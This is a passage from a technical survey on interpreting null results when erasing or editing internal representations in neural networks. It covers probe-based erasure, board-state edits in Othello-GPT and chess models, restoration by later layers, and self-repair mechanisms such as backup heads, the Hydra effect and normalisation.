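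This could mislead someone testing Othello-GPT, whose discs can be labelled either black and white or "mine" and "yours". Suppose they ran LEACE with the labels black, white and empty. Each colour alternates between "mine" and "yours" from turn to turn, so the mean activations for black and for white discs both lie about halfway between the means for "mine" and "yours". Because the black and white means nearly coincide before any erasure, LEACE would remove little except the difference between empty and occupied squares. New linear probes for colour would fail, which would seem to confirm that the board representation was gone, but the linear code for "mine" and "yours" would remain almost intact.

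No general method exists for removing nonlinear copies. Belrose and colleagues note that earlier attempts used families of nonlinear functions called kernels, but erasing a property for one kernel did not reliably erase it for others. They conjecture that erasing a property completely while preserving other information is computationally intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated. In the worst case, the activations could contain the property in encrypted form.

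A nonlinear probe is still worth training after an ablation, but its score should be compared with scores on the untrained and intact networks. Such probes got about 74% of squares right on an untrained version of Othello-GPT, so a score of 74% after an ablation may mean only that the probe is computing part of the board from the moves. A score near 98%, as on the intact network, would mean that the ablation had missed a usable copy of the board state.

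### Scoring an intervention

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines two scores that address these concerns. Completeness measures how fully an intervention changed its target property, and selectivity measures how little it changed other properties. Both scores are calculated from the outputs of validation probes, which give a probability for each value of a property. The researchers trained these probes on separate data and never on altered activations. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q is their total variation, TV(p, q) = ½ Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|.

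- For an edit, completeness is C = 1 − TV(p, p\*), where p is the probe's output afterwards and p\* gives the new value a probability of 1.
- For a removal, it is C = 1 − (k/(k − 1))·TV(p, u), where k is the number of possible values and u gives each of them the same probability.
- Selectivity is S = 1 − TV(q′, q)/m, where q and q′ are the probe's outputs for an untargeted property before and after, and m is the largest distance possible.
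- Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, R = 2CS/(C + S). An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but low completeness, so it scores badly.

The experiment used sentences in which BERT had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The targeted property was the number of the subject, and the untargeted one was the number of a nearby noun, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". At the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting, the scores were:

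| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | linear edit | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | nonlinear edit | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | nonlinear edit | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | nonlinear edit | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

RLACE searches for the subspace whose removal most impairs a classifier that keeps adapting. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but moves each activation to the opposite side of their decision boundaries. The three nonlinear methods change activations by following the gradient of a nonlinear probe. The two removal methods, INLP and RLACE, were the least reliable across nearly all layers.

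The completeness score doesn't establish that INLP leaves two thirds of the information behind. As Canby and colleagues point out, no English sentence has a subject with its number deleted, so the validation probes were never trained on anything like an erased activation. If a probe gave the output "singular, 90%" for every erased activation, completeness would be only 0.2, even though this constant output would carry no information about the sentence.

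A high score can also mislead. If the validation probe and the original probe both rely on x₂, then deleting x₂ could make the validation probe's output uniform even though x₁ is untouched. A probe retrained on the altered activations would quickly learn to read x₁. Canby and colleagues prefer frozen probes because the network is also frozen and cannot adapt to the intervention. That is reasonable for predicting what the network will do, but retraining is a better way to check whether a null result occurred while the information was still readable.

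Their experiments offer some indirect evidence that incomplete interventions produce false negatives. Across most methods and settings, more complete interventions changed BERT's choice of verb more.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, try to avoid the mismatch between probe and network by not using a probe. They change the activations along the gradient that raises the logit of the desired word relative to the original one. On the same kind of verb-agreement data, this method scored 0.87 for reliability on Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model, compared with 0.77 for AlterRep. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, the scores were 0.89 and 0.49. The method looks promising for controlling a model, but it is poorly suited to testing whether the network uses a property. Itselects whichever change moves the output most, so a change in the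 output isn't evidence that the network relies on the property.

### The retrained-probe test on Othello-GPT

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* applies the retraining check to the board state. The researchers trained a linear probe for each square on the residual stream at the end of layer 5, using 50,000 games. The probes classified 99.4% of squares correctly in 10,000 other games. Each probe has three directions, one for each state a square can be in, but only the differences between them affect its answer, and those differences span two dimensions. The researchers set the activations' components in these two dimensions to zero and trained a new probe on the same games. The new probe's accuracy was 33%, which they describe as no better than random and as "confirming uniqueness of the board state representation".

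The 33% accuracy is well below what a competent probe would get with no information from the activations. Such a probe can still learn which label is most common, so after a perfect erasure its accuracy should equal that label's share of the data. Canby and colleagues make the same point about retrained probes. In Othello, always guessing "empty" is right about 53% of the time. The four centre squares are never empty, so always guessing the more common of the two colours there is right at least half the time.

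The 33% is most likely a balanced score, which averages the accuracies for "mine", "yours" and "empty" with equal weight. Always guessing the same state would then score exactly one third, and the researchers' interpretation of the result would hold. If the 33% is ordinary accuracy, the new probe failed to learn even how common each state is, and its failure is weak evidence about what the activations contain. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of always guessing the most common state, which would settle this.

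Even on the favourable reading, it is surprising that removing two dimensions was enough. In the noisy example, projecting out the first probe's direction left a new probe well above chance. Othello also provides clues to a square's state outside that square's own code. The board fills up as the game goes on, so any record of the move number helps predict whether a square is empty. The states of neighbouring squares help too. A linear probe should be able to use some of this information unless the two deleted directions happened to contain all of it.

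"Uniqueness" is also too broad a word for what this test can show. The test covers only linear codes at the end of one layer, in the vector for the current move. It doesn't rule out a nonlinear code in the same vector, a copy at another token position that later attention heads could read, or a copy that a later layer recomputes. The researchers also didn't pass the altered activations through the rest of the network, so the test by itself doesn't show whether these directions affect the predicted moves.

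A stronger version would fit LEACE to the mine/yours/empty labels and retrain both kinds of probe on new games. The linear probe's score should fall to the share of the most common label for each square, and the nonlinear probe's score should fall to about what it achieves on an untrained network. If both scores fall that far and the predicted moves still barely change, a leftover copy in that vector is unlikely to explain the null result.

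## Checking whether later layers restore the state

A retrained probe can confirm that a state is gone from the ablated layer, but later layers may restore it before the network uses it. In the toy network with a restored state, removing *a* had no effect because a later layer read the history again. A null result is therefore a good reason to look for the state at every later layer too.

### How a removed state can come back

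A transformer's activations form a grid, with a column for each position in the sequence and a row for each layer. Attention heads at one position can read only the vectors at that position and earlier ones. An ablation of the current board usually changes only the column for the latest move, since the next-move prediction comes from there. All the earlier columns stay as they were in the intact run.

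Suppose we remove the encoding of one disc from the vector for move 20, after layer 5. The vectors for moves 1 to 19 still encode the board as it stood after each of those moves, and heads in layers 6 to 8 can copy from them. The vector for move 19 would be an especially good source, because its board differs from the current one only at the square just played and the discs that flipped. "Mine" and "yours" have also swapped, because it is now the other player's turn, but a head can swap them back with the linear map it applies to whatever it reads.

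Later layers could also recompute the removed state from information left in the ablated column. Removing the coordinate along a probe's direction deletes everything that earlier layers wrote along that direction, but not what they wrote along others. Those other directions can include a record of the moves played. Nanda and colleagues also found a separate linear code for which discs the latest move flipped.

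The state can return even if no later layer reacts to the ablation. Suppose a positive coordinate means "mine" and a negative one means "yours". In the intact network, the coordinate is 5 after layer 5, then layer 6 always adds 1 and layer 7 always adds 0.5.

| Intervention after layer 5 | After layer 5 | After layer 6 | After layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
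| Sign reversed | −5 | −4 | −3.5 |

One layer after the removal, a sign-based probe would output "mine" again, though the signal is weaker. After the sign reversal, the probe outputs "yours" at every later layer. Edits that push the signal well past zero are therefore harder for later layers to undo than removals are, and a removal at one layer can give a null result where such an edit at the same layer works.

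In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define a world model by splitting a network into two functions applied in turn, f = f₂ ∘ f₁, and looking for the model in the space Z between them. Z has to include the vectors at every position, because later layers read more than the vector for the latest move. Z therefore also contains the moves, from which later layers could recompute the board. In Othello the moves determine the board, so no ablation at a single layer can rule out recomputation unless it removes the moves as well, which would damage much more than the board. The practical alternative is to remove the board state again at later layers.

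### Editing Othello-GPT's board at several layers

Li and colleagues anticipated this problem when they first edited Othello-GPT's board. They thought that changing a single layer was "unlikely to be effective", since later layers would bring in information about the old board. They therefore chose a starting layer and edited every layer from there to the end, always at the latest move:

1. Run the network up to the starting layer.
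2. Change the activation x until a non-linear probe reads the desired state for one square. Each step is x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, where L measures how far the probe's output is from the desired board and α is the step size.
3. Run one more layer, then change its output in the same way.
4. Continue to the last layer and read off the predicted moves.

They tested this on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. The unreachable boards are the harder test because no game in the training data led to them. The error for each case is still the number of illegal moves predicted plus the number of legal moves left out, but legality now depends on the edited board.

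Nanda and colleagues later replaced the gradient steps with a single addition at each layer, x′ = x + αp, where p is the linear probe's direction for the new state. The average errors in the two studies were:

| Edit | Study | Error without edit | Error with edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc, reachable boards | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc, unreachable boards | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
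| Flip a disc | Nanda and colleagues | 2.723 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Edit the board after move 30 | Nanda and colleagues | 1.988 | 0.112 |
| Subtract the "just flipped" code for a disc | Nanda and colleagues | 1.686 | 0.486 |

These effects are large. Editing the board representation changes Othello-GPT's predictions even near the end of a game, where the model may also have shortcuts for predicting moves. The "just flipped" result shows that a second code, related to the board but distinct from it, also affects the output.

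The number of edited layers matters in both studies. Li and colleagues got their best results by starting at layer 4, which means editing five layers. Starting earlier was worse because the first layers have not yet built a reliable representation of the board. Starting very late was also worse because, although the probes decoded the new board correctly, the network had too few layers left to compute which moves were legal. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit enough layers, which is why they suspected leftover information or self-repair.

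Li and colleagues also recorded what looks like a restoration. In one game, they changed the colour of the disc on C4 in the network's representation at the fifth layer. The probe read the new colour there, but the old colour one layer later. When they repeated the edit at that layer and the following ones, the later layers no longer changed the disc back.

This is the most direct evidence of restoration in Othello-GPT, but it has two weaknesses. First, Li and colleagues discuss a single example and refer to 100 cases in supplementary material, without reporting how often restoration occurs. Second, each layer has its own probe. Gradient descent changes the activation until the layer-5 probe outputs the new colour, and that change may be smaller than the one a real difference in the board would cause. The layer-6 probe might then output the old colour even if layer 6 added no information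 about C4.

Applying the layer-6 probe to the edited layer-5 activation, before layer 6 runs, would separate these possibilities. If the probe already outputs the old colour there, the edit was too weak. If it outputs the new colour there but the old colour after layer 6, then layer 6 changed the disc back. This control makes sense for Othello-GPT because Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes at different layers have similar directions.

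Editing many layers is still standard. *MetaOthello* edits all eight layers at once, though it notes that this "may over-intervene". Its open questions include single-layer ablations and possible compensation.

### Editing one layer at a time

Single-layer edits sometimes work, despite early doubts. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda reversed the sign of a square's coordinate after layer 4, made no other edits, and found that the predicted moves changed as they should. Nanda tried this only on selected examples, found that it needed some tuning, and called it the weakest part of the investigation.

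Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, tested single layers more systematically. They took an unfinished game and two possible next moves, which lead to different boards. They ran the network on the second board and edited one layer so that a linear probe read the first board instead. If the network was using the board at that layer, its logits should become similar to those it would produce for the first board. They measured this with cosine similarity, averaged over 50 games, for every layer and a range of game lengths.

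The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no apparent effect in the last two layers, even though the probes there were close to their highest accuracy. Hazineh and colleagues also found that many attention heads attend to the moves of just one player, either the one about to move or the opponent.

| Layer | Probe accuracy (%) | Heads attending to one player's moves (%) |
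|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8 | 62.5 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 75.0 |
| 3 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |
| 5 | 99.1 | 87.3 |
| 6 | 99.5 | 87.4 |
| 7 | 99.5 | 21.7 |
| 8 | 99.5 | 26.7 |

Heads that gather one player's moves are natural candidates for building the board, and they become much rarer after layer 6. This fits the C4 example, in which layer 6 restored the old disc but later layers eventually stopped restoring it. This is only a correlation, because nobody in these studies disabled those heads to see whether the disc then stayed changed.

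Chess gives a similar curve with a clearer measure of success. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks on transcripts of human games, one character at a time. For 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move, subtracted that piece's probe direction from the activations, and sampled five new moves. An edit succeeds if the new moves are legal on a board without the piece. The unedited eight-layer network produced such moves 41.0% of the time, since it often moved the deleted piece. Editing four layers raised this to 90.4%. Editing one layer gave these success rates:

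| Layer edited | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 |

At the best layer, a single edit does nearly as well as four. (This is layer 4 in Karvonen's text and layer 5 in the table, presumably because one of them counts from 0.) Edits at the two ends of the curve seem to fail for different reasons. If the success rate measures the same thing as the legal-move rate, as it appears to, then 42.5% at layer 8 is a null result, because it is almost exactly the rate with no edit. The 7.7% at layer 1 is far below the unedited rate, so an edit there must have damaged the network.

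Karvonen also found that single-layer edits needed a larger push than multi-layer ones. We would expect this if later layers keep writing the original state, as in the example with the reversed sign, because a larger push leaves the coordinate on the new side even after those layers add to it.

### Restored, already read or never read

A removal or edit at one layer can fail because later layers restore the state, earlier layers have already used it, or the network never uses it. We can use Hazineh and colleagues' results to choose among these explanations for Othello-GPT's last two layers.

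Restoration can't explain the failure at layer 8, because only the unembedding follows that layer, and it turns the vector into logits without writing anything back. After layer 7, only one more layer could restore the board. It is also implausible that the network never uses the board, since edits in the middle layers change its moves.

The remaining explanation, which fits well, is that the network has probably turned the board into scores for possible moves by layer 7. These scores are already in the residual stream, so changing the board representation at that point doesn't change them. The board remains readable because deleting it wouldn't particularly help the network. Nanda had studied individual neurons and similarly thought that the board was complete by layer 4 and that layers 5 and 6 used it. Hazineh and colleagues also think that the board is largely finished by layer 5 and that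 the network relies on the version in the middle layers.

The layer where a probe reads a representation best may be a poor place to ablate it. In Othello-GPT, the last two layers are among the best for the probe and the worst for the edit. Someone who tested only layer 8 would get a null result, even though the same representation strongly affects the output at layer 5.

The same reasoning weakens one of Hazineh and colleagues' conclusions. They trained a one-layer network that made legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read the board from it. Edits to this board representation failed, so they concluded that the network didn't use it causally. But the probe accuracies suggest that the edits acted on the layer's output, after the network's only attention heads and only MLP. If so, the MLP could have read the board from the vector between the attention heads and the MLP,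 before the edit. In the full-size network, Nanda and colleagues could tell empty from occupied squares at that point in the first layer with 98.9% accuracy. Editing the vector there would be a fairer test. A four-layer network with one head per layer responded to edits much as the eight-layer network did.

In *MetaOthello*, one network learned both standard Othello and a copy of the game with scrambled move tokens. The researchers found a single rotation that converts the network's activations for one version into those for the other. Applying it at any one layer except the eighth made the network predict the correct moves for the other version. The rotation was probably applied at every position, so later layers would have had no unrotated board state to copy from other positions. That would explain why rotating the activations at one layer was enough.

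In the other example, the researchers steered networks trained on standard Othello mixed with a variant by adding a direction that represents which game is being played. With a variant that flips only the outermost trapped discs, this worked at layer 5 and had little effect elsewhere. With a variant that deletes trapped discs, it worked at layers 2 and 3 and had essentially no effect at layer 5. Steering at layer 2 also changed the board state represented at layer 5, where the score of the probe for the variant's board rose from 67.1% to 77.4%. Although these networks all have the same architecture, the right layer for one may be wrong for another.

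The three explanations predict different results when we move or extend a removal that had no effect at layer k:

| Explanation | Is the state readable again after layer k? | Start the removal earlier | Continue it through later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers restored it | Yes | May still have little effect | Output changes |
| Earlier layers had already read it | Not necessarily | Output changes | Little effect |
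| The network never reads it | Possibly | Little effect | Little effect |

If the state reappears in later layers, that doesn't show that its restoration caused the null result, because those layers may restore a state that the network doesn't use. Researchers can test this by comparing the effect of removing the state at one layer with the effect of removing it and also preventing later layers from restoring it.

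### Tracing the state and extending the removal

These predictions suggest a procedure for following up a null result at layer k:

1. Remove the state from the latest position after layer k, and confirm that a retrained probe can no longer find it there.
2. Let the network continue. At each later layer, apply the probe trained on the intact network, then train a new probe on the ablated activations.
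3. Calculate how much of the state has returned at each layer j, using R = (A − B)/(I − B). Here A is the probe's accuracy after the ablation, I is its accuracy on the intact network, and B is the accuracy that remained at layer k just after the removal.
4. Repeat the removal at layer k + 1, then at k + 2, and so on to the last layer, measuring the change in output each time. Use directions fitted separately to each layer.
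5. Do the same with removals that cover earlier positions as well.
6. Start again from other values of k, and plot the change in output against the number of layers covered.
7. Repeat the whole series with random directions, removing the same number at each layer.

For example, if a new probe gets 53% of squares right at layer k, 90% two layers later, and 99.5% at that later layer in the intact network, then R = 37/46.5, or about 0.8, which means that most of the readable state has come back.

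In step 2, the intact network's probe shows whether the state has returned in its usual form, which later layers are most likely to read. The new probe can also detect the state in an unusual form. If only the new probe succeeds, it is less certain that the network can use the restored state.

Removing the state from earlier positions as well helps show where a restored state comes from. If it no longer returns, later layers were probably copying it from those positions. If it still returns, they may be recomputing it from the moves, or converting a non-linear remnant into a form that a linear probe can read. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* found that a retrained probe failed to read the board at layer 5 after the removal, but didn't look for the board at later layers.

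A flat curve that rises once the removal covers several layers is the typical sign of restoration. But the curve can also rise because a wider removal does more damage to the network, which is why the random control matters. Even if no layer restores anything, a wide removal can hurt performance because it may stop the network from building the state in the first place. The state does matter to the network in that case, but the result is only weak evidence of what happened after the original ablation. Starting the removal at a layer where the state is already complete avoids part of this problem.

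Fitting directions separately at each layer matters because a concept's direction can change with depth. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) compared the directions at an early and a late peak for the same concept in several language models. The average cosine similarity for each concept was between 0.12 and 0.41. Even at 0.41, projecting out the early direction leaves 91% of the length of the late one (√(1 − 0.41²)). Projecting out the early direction at every layer could therefore leave most of the state in place at later layers, which would look the same as restoration.

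### The same check in other networks

Elazar and colleagues ran the tracing part of this procedure on BERT. They removed a linguistic property at one layer and trained new probes at every layer after it. When BERT could see the word itself, its part of speech came back strongly after removal at any of the first seven layers, with later probes only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points less accurate than on the intact network. In another case, removing part of speech at the second layer left the accuracy of all later probes between 32.7% and 42.1%. The word was presumably masked in this case, leaving BERT only the surrounding words to work from. The removal was linear in both cases, so some of the recovery may come from non-linear remnants in the same vectors.

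*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) took a probe that detects memorised text in Pythia-70M, a small language model, and projected out its direction at depth 4. The gap the probe measured fell from 0.643 to 0.161 at that depth, then partly recovered by depth 6. The model still recited the text, and the log-probability of each memorised token fell by only 0.053 to 0.116 nats, compared with 0.025 for other text.

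The paper concludes that the signal a probe reads and the structure that produces recall lie in separate directions. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. A quarter of the gap survived at the ablated depth, and the paper reports that later layers partly rebuilt the signal. Memorised text also lost at least twice as much log-probability as other text, so the direction may have played a small role in recall. Projecting the signal out at depths 4, 5 and 6 in the same run would better test whether recitation depends on it.

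A recurrent network makes the question simpler in one respect. It carries its past forward in a state that it updates at every time step, with no attention to older states, so later steps can't copy what an ablation removed from an earlier column. Aadithiyan (2026), in *Reading the Room*, studied a small version of DreamerV3, a system that learns to predict how a simulated environment will behave. The recurrent state contains a direction that tracks how often the model has recently been surprised. This is a fact about the model's own recent errors, not about the environment, but the test is the same. Aadithiyan removed the direction once and measured the effect on a probe at later steps, as a share of the initial effect:

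| Steps after removal (k) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed (%) | 100 | 81 | 60 | 50 |
| Predicted from 0.95ᵏ (%) | 100 | 95 | 77 | 60 |

The prediction comes from a separate finding that the probe's output resembles a running count of surprises, in which each surprise loses 5% of its weight per step. The effect fades faster than this in the first step, then by about 5% a step on average, as predicted. Old surprises would have faded from the count anyway, and new ones enter it, so the gradual loss doesn't require a mechanism for repairing the state.

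The same removal produced no clear change in next-step prediction error in any of five separately trained models. Restoration is a poor explanation for this, because 81% of the removal's effect on the probe remained one step later in the main experiment. More likely, the model doesn't use this direction for short-term prediction. In three of the five models, the removal did change a decision about when to check a real observation, far more often than removing random directions did. But that decision relies on the probe's score, so this change isn't independent evidence that the model uses the direction.

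In some language models, the choice of layer at which to remove a concept seems to matter little. In the Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT families, the concept's direction persisted through the layers after it formed, and removal suppressed the concept about equally well at any of them. Henry had expected removal to work best in the middle of the region where a concept forms. Removal at late layers did the least damage to other capabilities. The choice of layer mattered more in Qwen and Gemma. Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT are also older, so some other change in architecture could explain the difference.

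Henry calls the first pattern redundant encoding, but a direction that persists isn't necessarily redundant. Since the residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote, a single copy can be readable at every later layer. Removing that copy once removes it from all the layers that follow. The removal needs to cover later layers only if they write the concept again. Henry's suppression measure tracks how far apart the activations for two kinds of text remain, and Henry cautions that it has not been validated for steering a model's behaviour. A removal that lasts through every later layer by this measure could still leave the output unchanged.

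## Measuring how later components compensate

Even when an ablated state stays removed, the output may barely change because later components can alter what they add to it. In the toy networks, a dormant backup switched on when *a* disappeared, and an opposing unit stopped cancelling *a*. The third check on a null result tests for such responses by comparing the observed change in the output with the change that would have occurred if all later components had kept their original outputs.

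### The gap between predicted and observed change

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the difference between the two:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the observed change in the logit of the correct next token, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's own direct effect. When they resample a head's output from unrelated text, its new direct effect is usually close to zero, so ΔDE is roughly minus the original direct effect. For the head in the earlier example, this gives −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For the same head, other observed changes would mean:

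| Observed change in logit | Self-repair | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | No net compensation |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | Complete repair, and a null result |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Excessive repair |
| −0.9 | −0.4 | Later components work worse without the head |

The last case, which Rushing and Nanda call "downstream breakage", is not repair. The formula measures only the net result, so breakage in one component can hide repair in another.

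Apart from the final normalisation, the logit is a sum of the components' contributions, so any repair must come from later heads, later MLPs or the normalisation. Measuring each later component's direct effect before and after the ablation gives its share of the repair, and the normalisation accounts for the rest.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers first saw this kind of compensation in a study of one small task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A simple method for finding the answer, the indirect object "Mary", is to list the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

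GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Wang and colleagues traced most of the task to 26 heads with these roles:

- **Duplicate-token heads** act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where.
- **Previous-token and induction heads** work in pairs to produce the same signal by another route.
- **S-inhibition heads** act at the end of the sentence. They pick up this signal and steer the next group of heads away from "John".
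- **Name-mover heads** attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
- **Negative name-mover heads** also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.
- **Backup name-mover heads** do little of this work until the name movers are gone.

The network's score on the task is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averages 3.56. The three name movers have the largest positive direct effects on this score. To knock them out, Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with averages over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This removed the information about who was who but kept the grammar.

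Removing all three name movers lowered the score by only 5%. Wang and colleagues measured every head's direct effect again and found that heads whose positive effects had been small were now the main contributors. The negative name movers also contributed to the compensation, because they now lowered the correct name's score less, and one of them raised it.

The backup heads do not all behave alike. Wang and colleagues chose eight heads that had an effect of more than 2% after the knockout and belonged to no other group, a choice they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two attend equally to both names, one prefers "John", and one attends to the second "John" and pushes the output away from that name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a somewhat larger drop for the same knockout, 0.28 from an original 2.57, or 11%. It looks for backups by ranking components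 by how much more they matter after others are removed.

The three heads that do most of the name copying therefore look nearly irrelevant in an ordinary ablation test. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused this. Dropout switched off random parts of the network at each step of GPT-2's training, which would favor a network that could work without any one part.

### Whole layers of a larger model

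McGrath and colleagues tested that guess on a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, trained without any dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. For each prompt, they ablated one layer's attention or MLP output at the final position by replacing it with activations from 15 other prompts, and tracked the logit of the model's preferred answer. They first subtracted the average logit, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

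McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer hurt the prediction less than losing its direct effect alone would, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. When they ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed far more, while other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Their model was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, although it may still have strengthened the effect in GPT-2.

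Later MLPs compensated too. Many of them normally lower the score of the model's preferred answer, and they lowered it less when the layer promoting that answer was ablated. Attention did more of the compensating after early ablations, while the MLPs did almost all of it after an ablation at layer 23 of 32.

McGrath and colleagues plotted compensation against the direct effect of the ablated layer and fitted a straight line. At layer 23 the line accounted for 92% of the variance, which means that compensation there was highly predictable, not that the network restored 92% of the loss. The slope, which measures the fraction restored, was below one at every layer past the 13th. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, about 70% of the lost logit returned. Ablating a layer there with a direct effect of 2 would then lower the logit by only 0.6, so the test would greatly underestimate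 the layer's effect but still show some.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda asked whether the effect also occurs in ordinary text, and whether ablating a whole layer had exaggerated it. They ablated one attention head at a time in several Pythia and GPT-2 models and in Llama-7B, mostly over a million tokens of The Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. Each head matters for few tokens, so they also averaged their results over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest.

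Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, in every family of models. The repair was generally incomplete, so ablating a head still lowered the logit a little. Rushing and Nanda find this somewhat reassuring because a few components matter far more than the rest, so a search for important heads will usually still find them, even if it underestimates their effects.

Two heads in Pythia-410M showed clear repair on average, but on individual tokens the repair ranged from far below the head's direct effect to well above it. When repair exceeded the direct effect, the model predicted the next token better without the head. For another head in the same model, the direct effect and the loss from ablation had no clear relation.

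Researchers who find an average change near zero should therefore look at individual predictions. If an ablation lowers the correct logit by 0.3 in half of all cases and raises it by 0.3 in the other half, the average change is zero even though the logit changed in every case. The average absolute change would be 0.3.

### How normalisation produces repair

Some self-repair comes from the final normalization rather than from any head or neuron. Before the unembedding, a transformer divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. If an ablation shortens the vector, this number is smaller, so everything that remains is scaled up.

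In an extreme case, normalization repairs the damage completely. Suppose the final stream is (6, 8), with length 10, and one head supplied (0.6, 0.8) of it. Removing the head leaves (5.4, 7.2), with length 9. Dividing either vector by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), so the ablation has no effect on the output. This happens because the head's output points in the same direction as the stream. Real heads align only partly with the stream, so the repair is partial.

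Rushing and Nanda derive a formula for a head that has nothing after it except this normalisation. If S′ is the divisor after the ablation,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

The first term is the amount by which the existing logit grows, and the second is the loss of the head's contribution, also slightly enlarged. For a logit of 10, a head with a direct effect of 0.5, and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets 38% of the head's direct effect. With a ratio of 1.06, the terms are 0.60 and −0.53, and removing a helpful head raises the logit by 0.07.

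Ratios above 1 are common. On the tokens where one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M contributed most, the ratio exceeded 1 in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. This also explains the earlier finding that zeroing a helpful head can raise the correct logit. One such head was in that last layer, and Pythia runs a layer's heads and MLP in parallel, so no later component could have compensated.

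The researchers estimate that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair, but this figure is rough. They calculated it on the top 2% of tokens, as a share of each head's direct effect rather than of its repair, and limited each value to between 0 and 100%. Without those limits, some averages reached thousands of per cent, because dividing by a direct effect near zero gives very large values. They suggest treating the 30% as a sign that normalisation matters, not as a measurement.

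Other work finds that normalisation accounts for a smaller share. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes at most 4.5% of the compensation it audited to normalisation. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed ten name-moving heads from GPT-2 XL. Other components supplied 0.83 of the 0.97 logits of repair that followed, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. The studies used different models, tasks and measures, so the share probably varies with the setting. A tester can avoid having to estimate it by holding S at its intact value during the ablation.

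Normalisation is a limited concern for world representations, because multiplying a vector by a constant can't recreate a direction that the ablation has set to zero. But it can enlarge a surviving copy of the representation. Transformers also normalise the residual stream before each attention and MLP stage, so the enlargement can affect what later layers read.

### Neurons that stop erasing

In the other mechanism that Rushing and Nanda describe, a later component normally cancels part of an earlier one's output, like the opposing unit in the toy networks. If an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds with −0.7x, ablating the early component lowers the logit by only 0.3x, and the formula gives 0.7x of self-repair.

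Rushing and Nanda traced the effect to individual neurons. They ablated a head just before the last MLP in Pythia-160M and found the neuron that repaired the most on each token. In most cases, that neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less once the head was ablated, which they call anti-erasure. The MLP as a whole usually raised the correct token's logit, so measuring only whole layers would have hidden the erasing neurons.

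A few neurons can have a large effect. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each MLP, yet for one head, the most helpful neuron compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But selecting the neurons that helped most exaggerates their role, because other neurons changed in the opposite direction. About 60% of the neurons in the final layer barely changed, and the other 40% made many small changes that partly cancelled out.

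No fixed set of neurons seems to do the repair, either. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Freezing neurons chosen on one set of prompts may therefore miss the ones that compensate on another. Erasing neurons are already active in the intact network, so they aren't backups in the usual sense. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that most of what looks like repair is this kind of opposition, which exists before the ablation.

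### Freezing the components that respond

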